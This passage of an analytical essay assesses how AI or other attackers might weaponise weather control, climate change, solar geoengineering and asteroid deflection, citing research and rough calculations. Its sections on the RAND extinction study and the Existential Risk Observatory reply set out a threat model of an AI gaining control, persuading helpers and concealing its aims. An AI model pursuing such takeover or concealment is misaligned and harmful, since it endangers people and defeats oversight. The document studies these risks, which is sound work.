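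Researchers have since applied the approach to somewhat larger models to make extreme events rarer over a simulated century. Others have used a deep-learning model of the atmosphere to plan nudges several days ahead, and report steering a simulated hurricane away from a large city and weakening a simulated cold spell. In some highly simplified systems, control took only a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the system's energy. These fractions may not apply to real storms. Even if they do, a thousandth of the heat a hurricane releases is 600 billion watts, the output of about 600 large nuclear reactors.

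### Japan's Moonshot Goal 8

Japan has made weather control a national research goal. *Moonshot Goal 8*, published by the Cabinet Office, aims to make it possible by 2050 to change the timing, extent and intensity of typhoons and extreme rain. By 2030, researchers are to show on a computer that realistic interventions would reduce damage, and to test these interventions in experiments.

The programme began in 2022. *An overview of Japan's Moonshot Goal 8 R&D program* (Nakazawa, Miyoshi and colleagues, 2024) reports that forecasting had by then improved enough for scientists to start discussing control. The programme's director, Takemasa Miyoshi, also ran the butterfly experiment (Japan Science and Technology Agency, *Moonshot Goal 8*). According to an announcement of the programme's 2025 symposium (AlphaGalileo, *International Symposium for Moonshot Goal 8*), simulations have shown that human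 intervention can alter heavy rainfall, and the potential for controlling typhoons is "beginning to emerge". The organisers were preparing field experiments and considering the ethical and legal questions these would raise.

*The fourth-year overview of Japan's Moonshot Goal 8 R&D program* (Miyoshi, Nakazawa and colleagues, 2025) is a progress report by the people running the programme, and it concerns simulations. Field experiments on rain will face the same problem as Popeye and Stormfury, which is telling whether the treatment caused the result. Better forecasts should help, because researchers can compare the result with a reliable forecast of the untreated weather. Miyoshi and colleagues call prediction and control two sides of a coin. If they are right, the limits of forecasting also limit control.

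### How small a push could be

Errors in forecasts of large weather systems double roughly every two days, so growing a thousandfold takes about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024), or about twenty days. Forecasts of a particular day's weather are useful for around ten days, and meteorologists commonly put the theoretical limit at about two weeks. The table uses the same two-day doubling time for a deliberate push.

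| Days before the event | Growth of the push | Size of push, as a share of the desired effect | Could a forecast guide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 50% | Yes |
| 6 | 8 times | 13% | Usually |
| 10 | 32 times | 3% | Barely |
| 14 | 128 times | 0.8% | Probably not, even in theory |
| 20 | 1,024 times | 0.1% | No |

An intervention small enough to be attractive would have to come so early that nobody could tell where to aim it, and waiting until it could be aimed reliably would mean using far more force. Hoffman and colleagues recognised this problem and listed overcoming chaos among the advances needed for control.

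Where changes in the weather grow faster, a push grows faster, but so do forecast errors. Suppose the error in the measured starting state is e, and a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches E. If errors double n times before that happens, then E = e × 2ⁿ. A push of size p grows by the same factor, to p × 2ⁿ. For its effect to reach E while the forecast is still useful, p must be at least as large as e, however fast the doubling. As a rough rule, a single push much smaller than the uncertainty about the present weather can change the odds of an outcome but cannot reliably decide it.

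Repeated pushes are the best way around this rule. In the butterfly experiment, seven pushes of 0.05 in the same direction would add up to 0.35, slightly more than the error of 0.32 in the program's estimate. The program could then correct its aim and push again. A controller of real weather could also work in stages, without a twenty-day forecast. But it would have to keep its equipment in the right places for days and use much more force in total than one well-timed nudge would take.

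Better measurements would shrink e and allow smaller pushes, but with diminishing returns. Small motions in the air change faster than large ones, and errors in them soon spread to larger scales. A 1969 analysis by Lorenz, cited by Hoffman and colleagues, implies that doubling the detail of the observations extends the forecast only by about the lifetime of the smallest motion they capture. For thunderstorms, that is less than an hour. In ordinary turbulence, an eddy half as wide lasts about 0.63 times as long. If the first doubling added an hour, the second would add 38 minutes and the third 24, and even endless doublings would add less than three hours in total.

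### What more intelligence would change

A superintelligent system could build better models of clouds and storms, and it could search through far more combinations of place, time and type of intervention than Hoffman's group could. It might find parts of the atmosphere that are unusually sensitive to small changes, or a method that releases energy already stored in the air, as cloud seeding does. Deep-learning forecasting models already rival the best conventional ones and need much less computing to run, but they have learned from past weather, which includes few if any deliberate interventions. An intervention that works in such a model may work only because of an error in the model, and the only conclusive test is to try it outdoors.

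Reasoning cannot recover the positions of small eddies that nobody measured, because many different arrangements of the air fit the same readings and lead to different weather two or three weeks later. A superintelligent system could design cheap sensors, but covering the oceans and the upper air with them would take factories, launches and years of work. Reasoning cannot supply energy either. Better aim reduces the amount required, but warming ten billion tonnes of air still requires a source of heat.

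These limits also affect who could misuse the weather. Someone could use the same calculation to steer a storm away from an island or towards it. Only a few rich states could steer storms by force, for example with orbital power stations, and other governments could watch them build the equipment. More actors might be able to use small, well-aimed pushes, because weather agencies exchange much of their data and a capable AI system could do the planning.

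Small pushes would also be hard to detect. Henderson and colleagues suggested judging the size of a change by how likely it would be, given the known errors in the model and the observations. By that measure, a change well within those errors would look like ordinary uncertainty, and nobody could find it in the weather records. But a push that small could not reliably send a storm to a chosen city on a chosen day. That would take more force, with equipment that others could see. Attackers who only wanted to make bad weather slightly more likely might stay hidden, but they could not tell whether they had achieved anything, just as the Pentagon could not over Laos.

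## Deliberate damage to the climate

Climate is the average of the weather over decades, and it depends on how much energy the planet takes in and gives off. The Earth absorbs an average of about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre over its whole surface and radiates about the same amount back to space as heat. If something upsets this balance, the planet warms or cools until the two flows match again. Climate scientists call the initial imbalance a *radiative forcing*. A lasting forcing can shift the average weather, even though chaos makes it impossible to predict which day will be wet a month from now.

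The climate is easier to change than a storm. A forcing of one watt per square metre over the whole Earth comes to about 510 trillion watts, not far short of the heat an average hurricane releases, but nobody has to generate that power. A substance that reflects sunlight or traps heat redirects energy the Sun already supplies. It keeps doing so for as long as it stays in the air, and the timing of its release hardly matters.

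The climate responds slowly, however. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, cite simulations in which a sudden forcing produced about 7 per cent of its eventual warming within a month, a quarter within a year, half within a decade and three-quarters within a century. An attack on the climate is also hard to aim, because winds carry long-lived gases and fine particles around the globe. Anyone who overheated the planet would harm their own country too, which would deter most governments but not someone who wanted to kill everyone.

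### RAND's test of extinction by AI

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon considered an attacker of that kind in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report published in May 2025 by RAND, an American research organisation. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed, and then tried to prove this wrong. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

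They worked through three scenarios. For nuclear war, they found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction. Nine countries together hold a little over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, people would be too scattered for the explosions to reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the usable farmland.

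They could not rule out extinction by engineered pathogens or say whether it was likely. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to find and kill them by other means.

The third scenario was malicious geoengineering, a deliberate change to the climate to cause harm. Speeding up ordinary climate change would not be enough to cause extinction, since survivors could move as far as the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, would leave no habitable place on Earth. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".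 The report also concedes that AI's role in such a scheme is unclear.

Scientists already understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet, but an attacker would need an enormous amount of industrial capacity to use them deliberately and would have to keep others from noticing. A superintelligent AI might help to run the factories and disguise their purpose, but it could not reduce the tonnage of gas required by much without finding a more potent substance.

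Hiding production on this scale would be difficult. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The RAND scenario involves more than ten thousand times as much material. The production would have to be detected early, though, because there is no practical way to remove such gases from the air once they have spread.

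Vermeer and his colleagues identified four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the aim of causing it;
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to conceal what it was doing;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

They concluded that an AI lacking any of these would fail. In a case of misuse, a person could supply the aim and recruit the first helpers, which makes two of the requirements easier to meet. The last would remain hard, because someone or something would have to complete the attack even as deaths caused power stations and data centres to shut down, and a human attacker would be dying too.

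### From catastrophe to extinction

Catastrophe and extinction differ greatly in the number of survivors. Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, define a global catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly kill 10 to 25 per cent of the world's people and disrupt at least one critical global system. Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually restore the population. The table is based on a world population of 8.2 billion.

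| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4 billion |
| 25% | 6.2 billion |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.99995% | 4,100 |

An attacker who had already killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still have to kill 199 of every 200 survivors to reduce the population to about 4,000. The survivors would probably be the people who were hardest to reach, on remote islands or in shelters, so a method that had worked on cities might not work on them.

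The calculation may also understate the risk of extinction. If 820,000 people survived in small, isolated groups, every group might be too small to last. RAND's researchers accept that a population able to recover might still die out in the next natural disaster, and that an attacker could combine several methods. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, similarly describes extinction as something that may seem unlikely but that nobody can rule out.

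### If the AI is already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit organisation, objected that RAND had examined the wrong sequence of events. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), says that those who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. The essay argues that an AI, or a group of people led by one, could take control in the same way and then bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

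If this is right, it weakens two of the main objections to the climate scenario, that an attack would be slow and that it would be visible. Neither would matter to an attacker whom nobody could stop. The reply's criticism of the method is also fair, since a superintelligent system need not choose from a list of three weapons that people thought of first.

The example of Rotterdam is weaker evidence than the Observatory suggests. The Dutch army was already losing, and the Dutch had reason to expect that most of them would survive an occupation. People who knew that their conqueror meant to kill them all would have much less reason to surrender, so the conqueror would have to hide that aim. The argument also depends on someone or something being able to gain lasting control over the whole world. Whoever or whatever had that control could do many terrible things besides causing extinction, and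 the difficulty of poisoning the atmosphere would offer little protection.

### Solar geoengineering as a weapon

*Solar geoengineering* would cool the planet by reflecting slightly more sunlight back to space. In the best-known version, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would release fine particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most of the weather. Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth in a similar way. Supporters see solar geoengineering as a way to reduce the harm from global warming, and most of the research assumes this purpose, so there is little work on what a hostile planner could do. *It's Not the Climate, Stupid* criticises the research for imagining "a benign global planner".

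Joshua Horton and David Keith, who both study solar geoengineering, called the idea that it could be used as a weapon "either false or grossly overstated" in *Can Solar Geoengineering Be Used as a Weapon?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2021). Modern armed forces value precision, but particles in the stratosphere would soon circle the globe. Horton and Keith explain that an operator would have only crude control over how the cooling was divided between north and south. The Center for Climate and Security (2025), an American research institute, also considers the technique too imprecise to interest most militaries.

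Some specialists think this defines a weapon too narrowly. SRM360's *Could SRM Be Weaponised?* concludes that the technique is poorly suited to war, but includes a dissenting view that a state might use it to put a whole region at an environmental disadvantage over several years. The historian James Fleming co-wrote a reply to Horton and Keith, also published by the Council on Foreign Relations, objecting that their case rests on the technique as people currently envisage it.

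The dissenters are right that a weapon need not be precise, since a blockade is not. But a slow attack by this method would affect every country in a broad band of latitude, including neutrals and perhaps the attacker's allies, and the victims would have years to respond. Unlike with cloud seeding, other governments could see the aircraft and measure the particles, but they would still find it hard to prove that the particles had caused a particular drought. A state that intended harm would breach ENMOD, at least if its victim had joined the treaty.

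Superintelligent systems might make stratospheric particles easier to aim, by predicting regional effects more accurately or designing particles that behave differently, but they could not stop winds from mixing the stratosphere. The particles are more plausible as a threat, or as a way for a state to improve its own climate regardless of the effects on others. Tang and Kemp worry that a system built for a good purpose could gradually acquire new ones, such as improving growing conditions for crops in the country running it.

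### Who could do it

Using the highest estimates available at the time, Parker and Irvine assume that a very large deployment would cost about $50 billion for equipment and $12.5 billion a year to run. At that price the technique looks cheap compared with the damage from climate change, and Martin and Moore (2025) write that many states and even some private actors could afford it.

A deployer needs more than money. Horton, Smith and Keith conclude that only the United States and China could deploy stratospheric aerosol injection at scale over the objections of other countries (Salata Institute, *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, 2025). Horton's announcement of the paper, *New Paper on US, China, and Big Geoengineering* (2025), specifies a demanding scenario in which the deployment cools the planet by 1°C by the middle of the century. A smaller country could probably start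 a smaller programme, but it would need high-altitude aircraft, bases for them, and the strength to resist sanctions or attack for decades. A group acting in secret could release some particles, but could hardly keep a fleet flying long enough to change the climate.

The programmes of 2025 were far below this scale. In May 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced 21 projects in a research programme of about £57 million, including a few small outdoor experiments. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, was selling "cooling credits" and releasing reflective material from balloons, in quantities much too small to affect the climate. In April the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about the company's activities. Stardust, an Israeli-American company, raised $60 million later in the year to develop its own particles and a release system, and said that it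 would deploy them only for governments. The Center for Climate and Security wrote in September that the world was far from deployment.

A private company that held the only tested particle, or the only reliable means of delivery, would have some influence over which governments could use them. But the company could not give a small state the power to ignore the United States or China.

### Counter-geoengineering

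Cooling by one country would affect every country. The economist Martin Weitzman called this the "free driver" problem: if deployment is cheap, whichever capable state wants the most cooling sets the temperature for everyone. Other states could object, impose sanctions or threaten war. *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (Parker, Horton and Keith, 2018) considers another option, called counter-geoengineering.

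They distinguish two forms, both still theoretical. A *countervailing* response would add something that warms the planet, to offset the cooling. A *neutralising* response would remove the reflecting particles or make them ineffective. They think neutralising would be safer, because it would undo the original change without adding a new one, would leave less room for miscalculation, and might look less hostile.

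A simple game shows how the threat might work. State A would gain from cooling the planet, and State B would lose. If A goes ahead, B can either accept the cooling or counteract it. Parker and colleagues assume that B would rather counteract the cooling than accept it, and that both states would rather have no intervention than two that cancel out. A can therefore predict that B would counteract any cooling, leaving A worse off than if it had done nothing. So A does not intervene, and B does not have to carry out the threat.

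The threat works only if A believes it. For it to be credible, according to Parker and colleagues, counteraction would have to cost B much less than the damage B expected from the cooling, and its effects on health and the environment would have to be tolerable. Its effects would also have to fade about as quickly as the cooling, or the warming would continue long after A had given up. They compare a response that lasted for thousands of years to a "doomsday device". The same objection applies to the gases in RAND's extinction scenario, because a government that carried out a threat to release them would ruin its own country.

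A state that could credibly threaten to counteract another country's cooling would in effect have a veto over it. It could use the veto to stop a reckless neighbour, or to insist that others cut their emissions before they cooled the planet. In a climate emergency, it could also block cooling that nearly every other country wanted and demand concessions. Since neither side could be sure how determined the other was, both might keep escalating, one cooling the stratosphere while the other warmed the air below. But the climate responds slowly, and a single flight would have no detectable effect on global temperature, so governments could negotiate for months or years, rather than the minutes they might have in a nuclear crisis.

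### Stopping the cooling suddenly

Someone could also do harm by stopping solar geoengineering. The particles would offset the warming from greenhouse gases without removing the gases. If a large deployment ended abruptly, temperatures would rebound towards the level they would otherwise have reached. Researchers call this *termination shock*.

Parker and Irvine find that stopping artificial cooling is dangerous only if the cooling is substantial, ends suddenly and stays off for many months or longer. They suggest that the danger begins at a few tenths of a degree of cooling. About half of the rebound would come in the first decade, so ending 0.4°C of cooling would add roughly 0.2°C in that decade, about the peak rate of warming in an optimistic emissions scenario. A larger deployment could end safely if its operators took about 50 years to phase out each degree of cooling.

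The third condition gives people time to respond. If no one adds more particles, the fraction left after t years is about e^(−t). About 98 per cent remains after a week and 92 per cent after a month, and the amount takes more than eight months to fall by half. Temperatures lag behind the particles, so restoring the system within a few months would prevent any appreciable rise.

An attacker would find it hard to stop a large deployment, which would use hundreds of aircraft, probably at many airfields. A cyberattack could conceivably disable all the aircraft at once, and the risk would grow if the operators relied on an AI system to manage the fleet. Even then, the attacker would have to spend months preventing every capable government from restarting the deployment. Parker and Irvine calculate that the United States or China could lose 70 per cent of its economic output and still run the system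 alone, spending less than 1 per cent of what remained. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21 per cent.

Tang and Kemp think such calculations expect too much of governments in a crisis. They note that during the COVID-19 pandemic, another 3 billion vaccine doses would have cost at most $120 billion and brought benefits worth $17.4 trillion, yet production still fell short. They examine four ways in which stratospheric particles could contribute to a global catastrophe: direct damage to ecosystems, interaction with other disasters, stress on systems such as agriculture, and *latent risk*, meaning harm that occurs only if something else goes wrong. They consider direct damage unlikely to be catastrophic and latent risk the greatest concern. For example, smoke from a nuclear war might cool the planet at first, but the survivors could then face rapid warming because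 nobody was left to replenish the stratospheric particles.

The danger of a second disaster grows over time. Tang and Kemp cite a model that puts the chance of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9 per cent a year. If that figure were right and stayed constant, the chance over 50 years would be 1 − 0.991⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. Such estimates are few and uncertain, but a deployment that needed decades of uninterrupted peace would clearly be risky. Forgoing deployment is also risky. *Climate change, geoengineering, and existential risk* argues that stratospheric particles could remove the environmental part of the existential risk from climate change and make conflict over extreme warming less likely.

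Both sides agree that a small deployment would be far less dangerous than a large one, because little warming would follow if it stopped. They differ mainly over whether governments would restart a large one after a disaster. The vaccine comparison is imperfect, because sharing vaccines required rich countries to pay for others, whereas a country that restarted the cooling would also protect itself. But Parker and Irvine's confidence depends on several countries being able to take over. If Horton, Smith and Keith are right that only the United States and China could deploy at scale against opposition, perhaps not many more countries could do so quickly after a disaster, even with everyone's consent. A war between those two could leave both unable to restart the cooling.

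## Asteroid deflection as a possible weapon

People could stop an asteroid from hitting the Earth by giving it a small push years beforehand, and a similar push could in principle steer a harmless asteroid into the Earth. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this the "asteroid deflection dilemma". Skeptic's *An Uneasy Alliance* recounts that he compared it to the story of Camarina, a Greek city in Sicily whose people drained a marsh to improve public health and so let in the enemies who destroyed them. *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, an analysis by the donor advisory organisation Founders Pledge, traces the worry to the aerospace writer Dandridge Cole in the early 1960s, about thirty years before Sagan's comparison.

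### Sagan and Ostro's argument

The fullest statement came from Sagan and Steven Ostro of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994). They estimated that an asteroid 1.5 kilometres across hitting Earth would release as much energy as 100,000 megatons of TNT, end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people.

They argued that any method of deflecting such an asteroid could also be used to cause a collision. Hitting the Earth would be harder than missing it, but not by orders of magnitude. The necessary rockets, telescopes and nuclear weapons were likely to spread to many countries within decades. They also argued that no one could rely on rulers to hold back, since in 1945 Hitler had ordered his forces to destroy what his own people needed to survive.

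Astronomers knew of about 100 asteroids around a kilometre across, and only about one of these a century would pass close enough for someone to divert it into the Earth. They believed that about 2,000 existed, so a complete catalogue would raise the number of opportunities to about one every five years. Sagan and Ostro nevertheless supported a proposed survey, which would have found more than 95 per cent of the large asteroids within 30 years for $300 million. They opposed building the means of deflection before anyone had found a threatening object, because the warning would probably be decades long and almost nothing would be lost by waiting. Comets from the outer solar system might give only a few months' warning, but Sagan and Ostro thought the world could not afford a defence against them.

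### Comparing the two risks

Sagan and Ostro estimated that global impact catastrophes occur naturally about once every 500,000 years on average. That is a risk of two in a million a year, or about one in 5,000 a century. If each catastrophe killed 1.5 billion people, the average would be 3,000 deaths a year, compared with about three million from smoking at the time.

A perfect defence would remove that risk of two in a million, but people would be in more danger with the technology than without it if its yearly chance of successful misuse were greater than that. For an imperfect defence the limit is lower. If *n* is the natural risk, *s* the share of impacts the defence would stop and *m* the chance of misuse, the technology does more harm than good when *m* > *s* × *n*. A defence that stopped half of all impacts would be worth having only if the chance of misuse stayed below one in a million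 a year. The number of holders also matters, as in Bostrom's argument about devastating inventions. If ten governments had a perfect defence, each would have to keep its own chance of misuse below about one in five million a year.

Fox Weather's *Dangerous asteroid no longer expected to hit the moon in 2032* reports a more recent NASA estimate that an object large enough to threaten civilisation hits Earth only once every few million years. If the interval is three million years, the natural risk is a sixth of Sagan and Ostro's figure, so a sixth of the chance of misuse would be enough to outweigh it.

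The hard part is estimating *m*. Sagan and Ostro thought misuse had "unknown but probably much higher annual probabilities" than a natural impact. Their examples show that some rulers might want to destroy a civilisation, but not how often such a ruler would have a space programme, a suitable asteroid and enough time. Nobody can forecast politics well enough to tell a yearly chance of one in a million from one in a hundred thousand. The comparison should also count only the danger that deflection adds. If a ruler who used an asteroid would otherwise have killed as many people with a pathogen, deflection added no deaths.

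The philosopher Toby Ord takes a similar position to Sagan's in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He considers a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely but possibly a bigger risk than a natural one. He includes accidents, for example while someone is moving an asteroid to mine it. The natural risk is so small that even a very small chance of misuse could exceed it.

### How a small push moves an asteroid

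The Earth travels the length of its own diameter in about seven minutes, so an asteroid can miss it by arriving slightly early or late. The most efficient push is usually along the asteroid's path, because its effect builds up with every orbit. For a nearly circular orbit of radius *a*, where the asteroid moves at speed *v*, the effect of a small change in speed Δ*v* follows in three steps:

- A push in the direction of travel adds energy and enlarges the orbit: Δ*a*/*a* = 2Δ*v*/*v*.
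- By Kepler's third law, the time *T* for one orbit grows as *a* to the power 1.5, so Δ*T*/*T* = 1.5 × Δ*a*/*a* = 3Δ*v*/*v*.
- After a time *t*, the asteroid is therefore late by *t* × 3Δ*v*/*v*. At speed *v*, that delay puts it a distance of 3 × Δ*v* × *t* behind where it would have been.

Pushing an asteroid forwards along its orbit makes it fall behind its original position. The distance it falls behind is about three times the change in speed multiplied by the time elapsed. Shifting the arrival point by one Earth radius (6,371 kilometres) over ten years (about 316 million seconds) therefore takes a change in speed of 6,371 km ÷ (3 × 316 million s), or about 0.7 centimetres a second. With one year's notice, the change would have to be ten times greater.

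Real orbits are more or less elliptical, so this is only a rough guide. Earth's gravity also pulls in passing objects, which makes the target about 20 per cent wider for an asteroid that strikes at 20 kilometres a second.

### What DART achieved

NASA tested asteroid deflection on 26 September 2022 with DART, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test. A spacecraft of about 500 kilograms hit Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 metres across, at about 6.1 kilometres a second. Dimorphos orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos, and neither threatens the Earth. The two regularly pass through each other's shadows, which dims their combined light, so astronomers could time the orbit from the ground.

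Thomas, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact*, found that the impact had shortened Dimorphos's orbit from 11.92 hours to 11.37, a change of 33.0 minutes, give or take one minute. They got the same result by two methods, one of which included radar data. Later observations refined the change to 33.240 minutes, with an uncertainty of 0.024, according to *A change of the rotation period of asteroid (65803) Didymos* (2026). If Dimorphos had only absorbed the spacecraft's momentum, the change would have been about seven minutes. Most of it came from the recoil as the impact threw rock backwards off the asteroid.

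*High-Speed Boulders and the Debris Field in DART Ejecta* (2025) gives the change in Dimorphos's speed along its orbit as 2.7 millimetres a second, which agrees with the rule above. Dimorphos circles Didymos at about 17 centimetres a second, so its period should have changed by 3 × 0.27 ÷ 17, or a little under 5 per cent. The actual change was 33 minutes, which is 4.6 per cent of the original period.

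The same change in speed would take about 25 years to move the arrival point of an asteroid orbiting the Sun by one Earth radius. That could be enough to save a city from an asteroid of Dimorphos's size. An asteroid 1.5 kilometres across has about a thousand times Dimorphos's volume. If it had the same density and threw off debris in the same way, DART's impact would shift it by only about 2.6 kilometres in ten years. For such large bodies, Sagan and Ostro expected only nuclear explosions to be strong enough in the near future.

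Their comparison therefore applies poorly to the technology that NASA has tested. They weighed misuse against impacts that threaten civilisation, but smaller asteroids hit Earth far more often. One the size of a football field hits about every 2,000 years, according to Fox Weather. A spacecraft that can deflect an asteroid of that size has almost no ability to push a large one away from Earth or towards it. Von Neumann thought that nobody could separate the useful applications of a technology from the harmful ones, but here asteroid size separates them fairly well, at least until someone builds a much stronger deflector.

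### Aiming is harder than missing

Founders Pledge argues that defenders have an advantage because they only have to make the asteroid miss the Earth, while an attacker has to hit it. If an asteroid were due to pass at the distance of the Moon, about 60 Earth radii away, an attacker would have to shift it by 60 radii with an error of no more than about one, so the push would have to be accurate to within about 2 per cent. To shift it that far in ten years, the attacker would have to change its speed by about 40 centimetres a second, roughly 150 times what DART achieved on a much smaller body. Changing only the time of arrival would fail unless the asteroid's orbit nearly crossed the Earth's. Defenders start with an asteroid whose orbit already crosses the Earth's, and pushing it twice as far as necessary does no harm.

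DART came nowhere near 2 per cent accuracy. Before the test, predictions of the change in Dimorphos's orbital period ranged from about seven minutes to more than 40, depending on what the asteroid was made of. Images from the European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft, released in November 2026, show more surprises: Dimorphos has a crater across its full width and is tumbling chaotically, and hundreds of boulders orbit it and its companion, Didymos (IT-Online, *Hero reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact*, 2026). Michael Kueppers, Hera's mission scientist, told Reuters that researchers need to understand what the impact did before they can use the method on another asteroid (The Straits Times, *New images reveal crater on asteroid struck by DART spacecraft*).

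Repeated pushes would reduce this difficulty. Sagan and Ostro advised defenders to "herd" an asteroid with a series of small explosions, measuring its orbit after each one, and an attacker could correct errors in the same way. Slower methods allow finer control. A gravity tractor, for example, is a spacecraft that hovers beside an asteroid and pulls it by gravity alone. *Threat Mitigation*, a paper on the method, describes it as insensitive to the asteroid's structure, surface and rotation. Such precision may matter more for misuse than strength does, which is presumably why Founders Pledge suggests banning highly manoeuvrable deflection systems as one possible safeguard.

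A less ambitious kind of misuse would not require a precise push. If an asteroid were already going to hit the Earth, a partial deflection would move the impact to a different place. *From impact refugees to deterritorialized states* (2021) discusses this as the "Real Deflection Dilemma", in which a mission to protect one place puts previously safe people at risk. A government could exploit this by protecting its own territory with less concern for where the asteroid hit instead, but it would have to wait for an asteroid that was already going to hit.

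### The warning time and asteroid 2024 YR4

Deflecting an asteroid is slow. *Directed Energy Missions for Planetary Defense* (2016) proposed a spacecraft that would vaporise part of an asteroid's surface with a laser, so that the escaping gas would push the asteroid. Lubin, Hughes and colleagues calculated that the laser would need to run for between one and 15 years to deflect an asteroid 325 metres across. While the asteroid then travelled to the Earth, other countries could see it coming and perhaps push it away again.

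The asteroid 2024 YR4 showed how well the world can watch for such a threat. A telescope in Chile first observed it on 27 December 2024. On 29 January 2025 the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies, announced that the chance of it hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 had risen above 1 per cent, the level at which the network issues a notice. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* says this was the network's first threat notice. The estimate peaked at 3.1 per cent in February, according to Discover's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Strike the Moon in 2032*. More observations then lowered it, and the network issued its final notice on 24 February. IAWN's *2024 YR4* gives the asteroid's diameter as about 60 metres, enough to devastate a city but much too small to threaten civilisation.

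Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a 4.3 per cent chance of hitting the Moon. NASA (2026) ruled out the collision after the James Webb Space Telescope, the only telescope that could still detect the asteroid, observed it twice in February 2026. It should pass about 21,200 kilometres above the lunar surface. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) gives a distance of 22,900 kilometres, plus or minus 800, which is consistent if measured from the Moon's centre. Astronomers could thus predict the asteroid's position almost seven years ahead, while forecasters cannot reliably predict a storm two weeks ahead.

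This predictability would make tampering much easier to prove than it is with the weather. 2024 YR4's impact odds changed because astronomers measured its orbit better, not because the orbit changed. If someone pushed an asteroid, new observations would stop fitting the old orbit, and few natural causes could explain a large, sudden change. Debris might also reveal a spacecraft impact. DART's debris trail stretched for more than 10,000 kilometres, according to ETV Bharat's *Hera Probe Reveals Stadium-Sized Crater On Asteroid Hit By NASA Spacecraft* (2026).

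A change in an asteroid's path can be detected only if someone is observing it. From the spring of 2025, only the James Webb Space Telescope could have detected a change in the path of 2024 YR4, and astronomers had not expected to see the asteroid again until 2028. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) warns that a lack of follow-up observations can limit how well astronomers assess such objects. Large asteroids are brighter and easier to track, but Sagan and Ostro still doubted that governments would share all their data or pay to watch for nuclear explosions 300 million kilometres away.

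Even if defenders noticed an attack, they could push the asteroid away only if they had a deflection system or could build one in time. This is a reason to develop the technology now, although Sagan and Ostro advised waiting. They considered giving the technology to several countries that could counter one another, but thought the idea "wildly unrealistic".

### Faster and cheaper weapons

Few attackers would choose an asteroid. It would be indiscriminate and usable only once, and the political dispute behind the attack might be over before it arrived. The climate effects of a large impact would also reach the attacker's own country. Founders Pledge quotes a RAND study from 2002, *Space Weapons, Earth Wars*, which found that asteroids "might be of only academic interest" to countries with nuclear weapons. Large asteroids are scarce, but according to the study, someone who waited a month or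 two could routinely find a small one with the destructive power of a nuclear weapon. It would then take months more to arrive.

An appeal to military good sense is less reassuring because, as Founders Pledge concedes, the Soviet Union developed biological weapons of doubtful military use, and cults such as Aum Shinrikyo have wanted mass death for its own sake. But such groups would find pathogens much cheaper than a space programme. This argument about cost is the strongest reply to Sagan and Ostro, because it holds even for people who want to kill everyone. Sagan and Ostro claimed that a small number of nuclear weapons could destroy global civilisation only by diverting an asteroid, but that does not make diverting an asteroid the easiest way to destroy it.

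International law already discourages the most powerful methods of deflection. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 (quoted in full in *Minimum Safe Distances for DE-STAR Space Lasers*, 2024) forbids its parties from stationing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in space. Sagan and Ostro presumed that governments would relax this rule if an asteroid threatened civilisation. ENMOD, which also covers outer space, would probably forbid one party from directing an asteroid at another.

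### Superintelligent guidance and industry in space

The difficulty of aiming would probably be the first of these protections to weaken. Asteroids move according to well-understood laws, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about what an asteroid is made of and how it would respond to a push. A superintelligent system could plan the measurements and use the result of each push to correct the next. Defenders could use the same systems and would still have the easier task.

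Moving a heavy asteroid would take large-scale industry in space, with powerful engines and plenty of energy, as well as guidance. That industry would also bring more asteroids within reach, including some that now pass too far away. If companies regularly moved asteroids to mine them, an attacker could disguise the early stages of an attack as ordinary mining. Other governments might see every movement and still not know which one was hostile until late in the flight.

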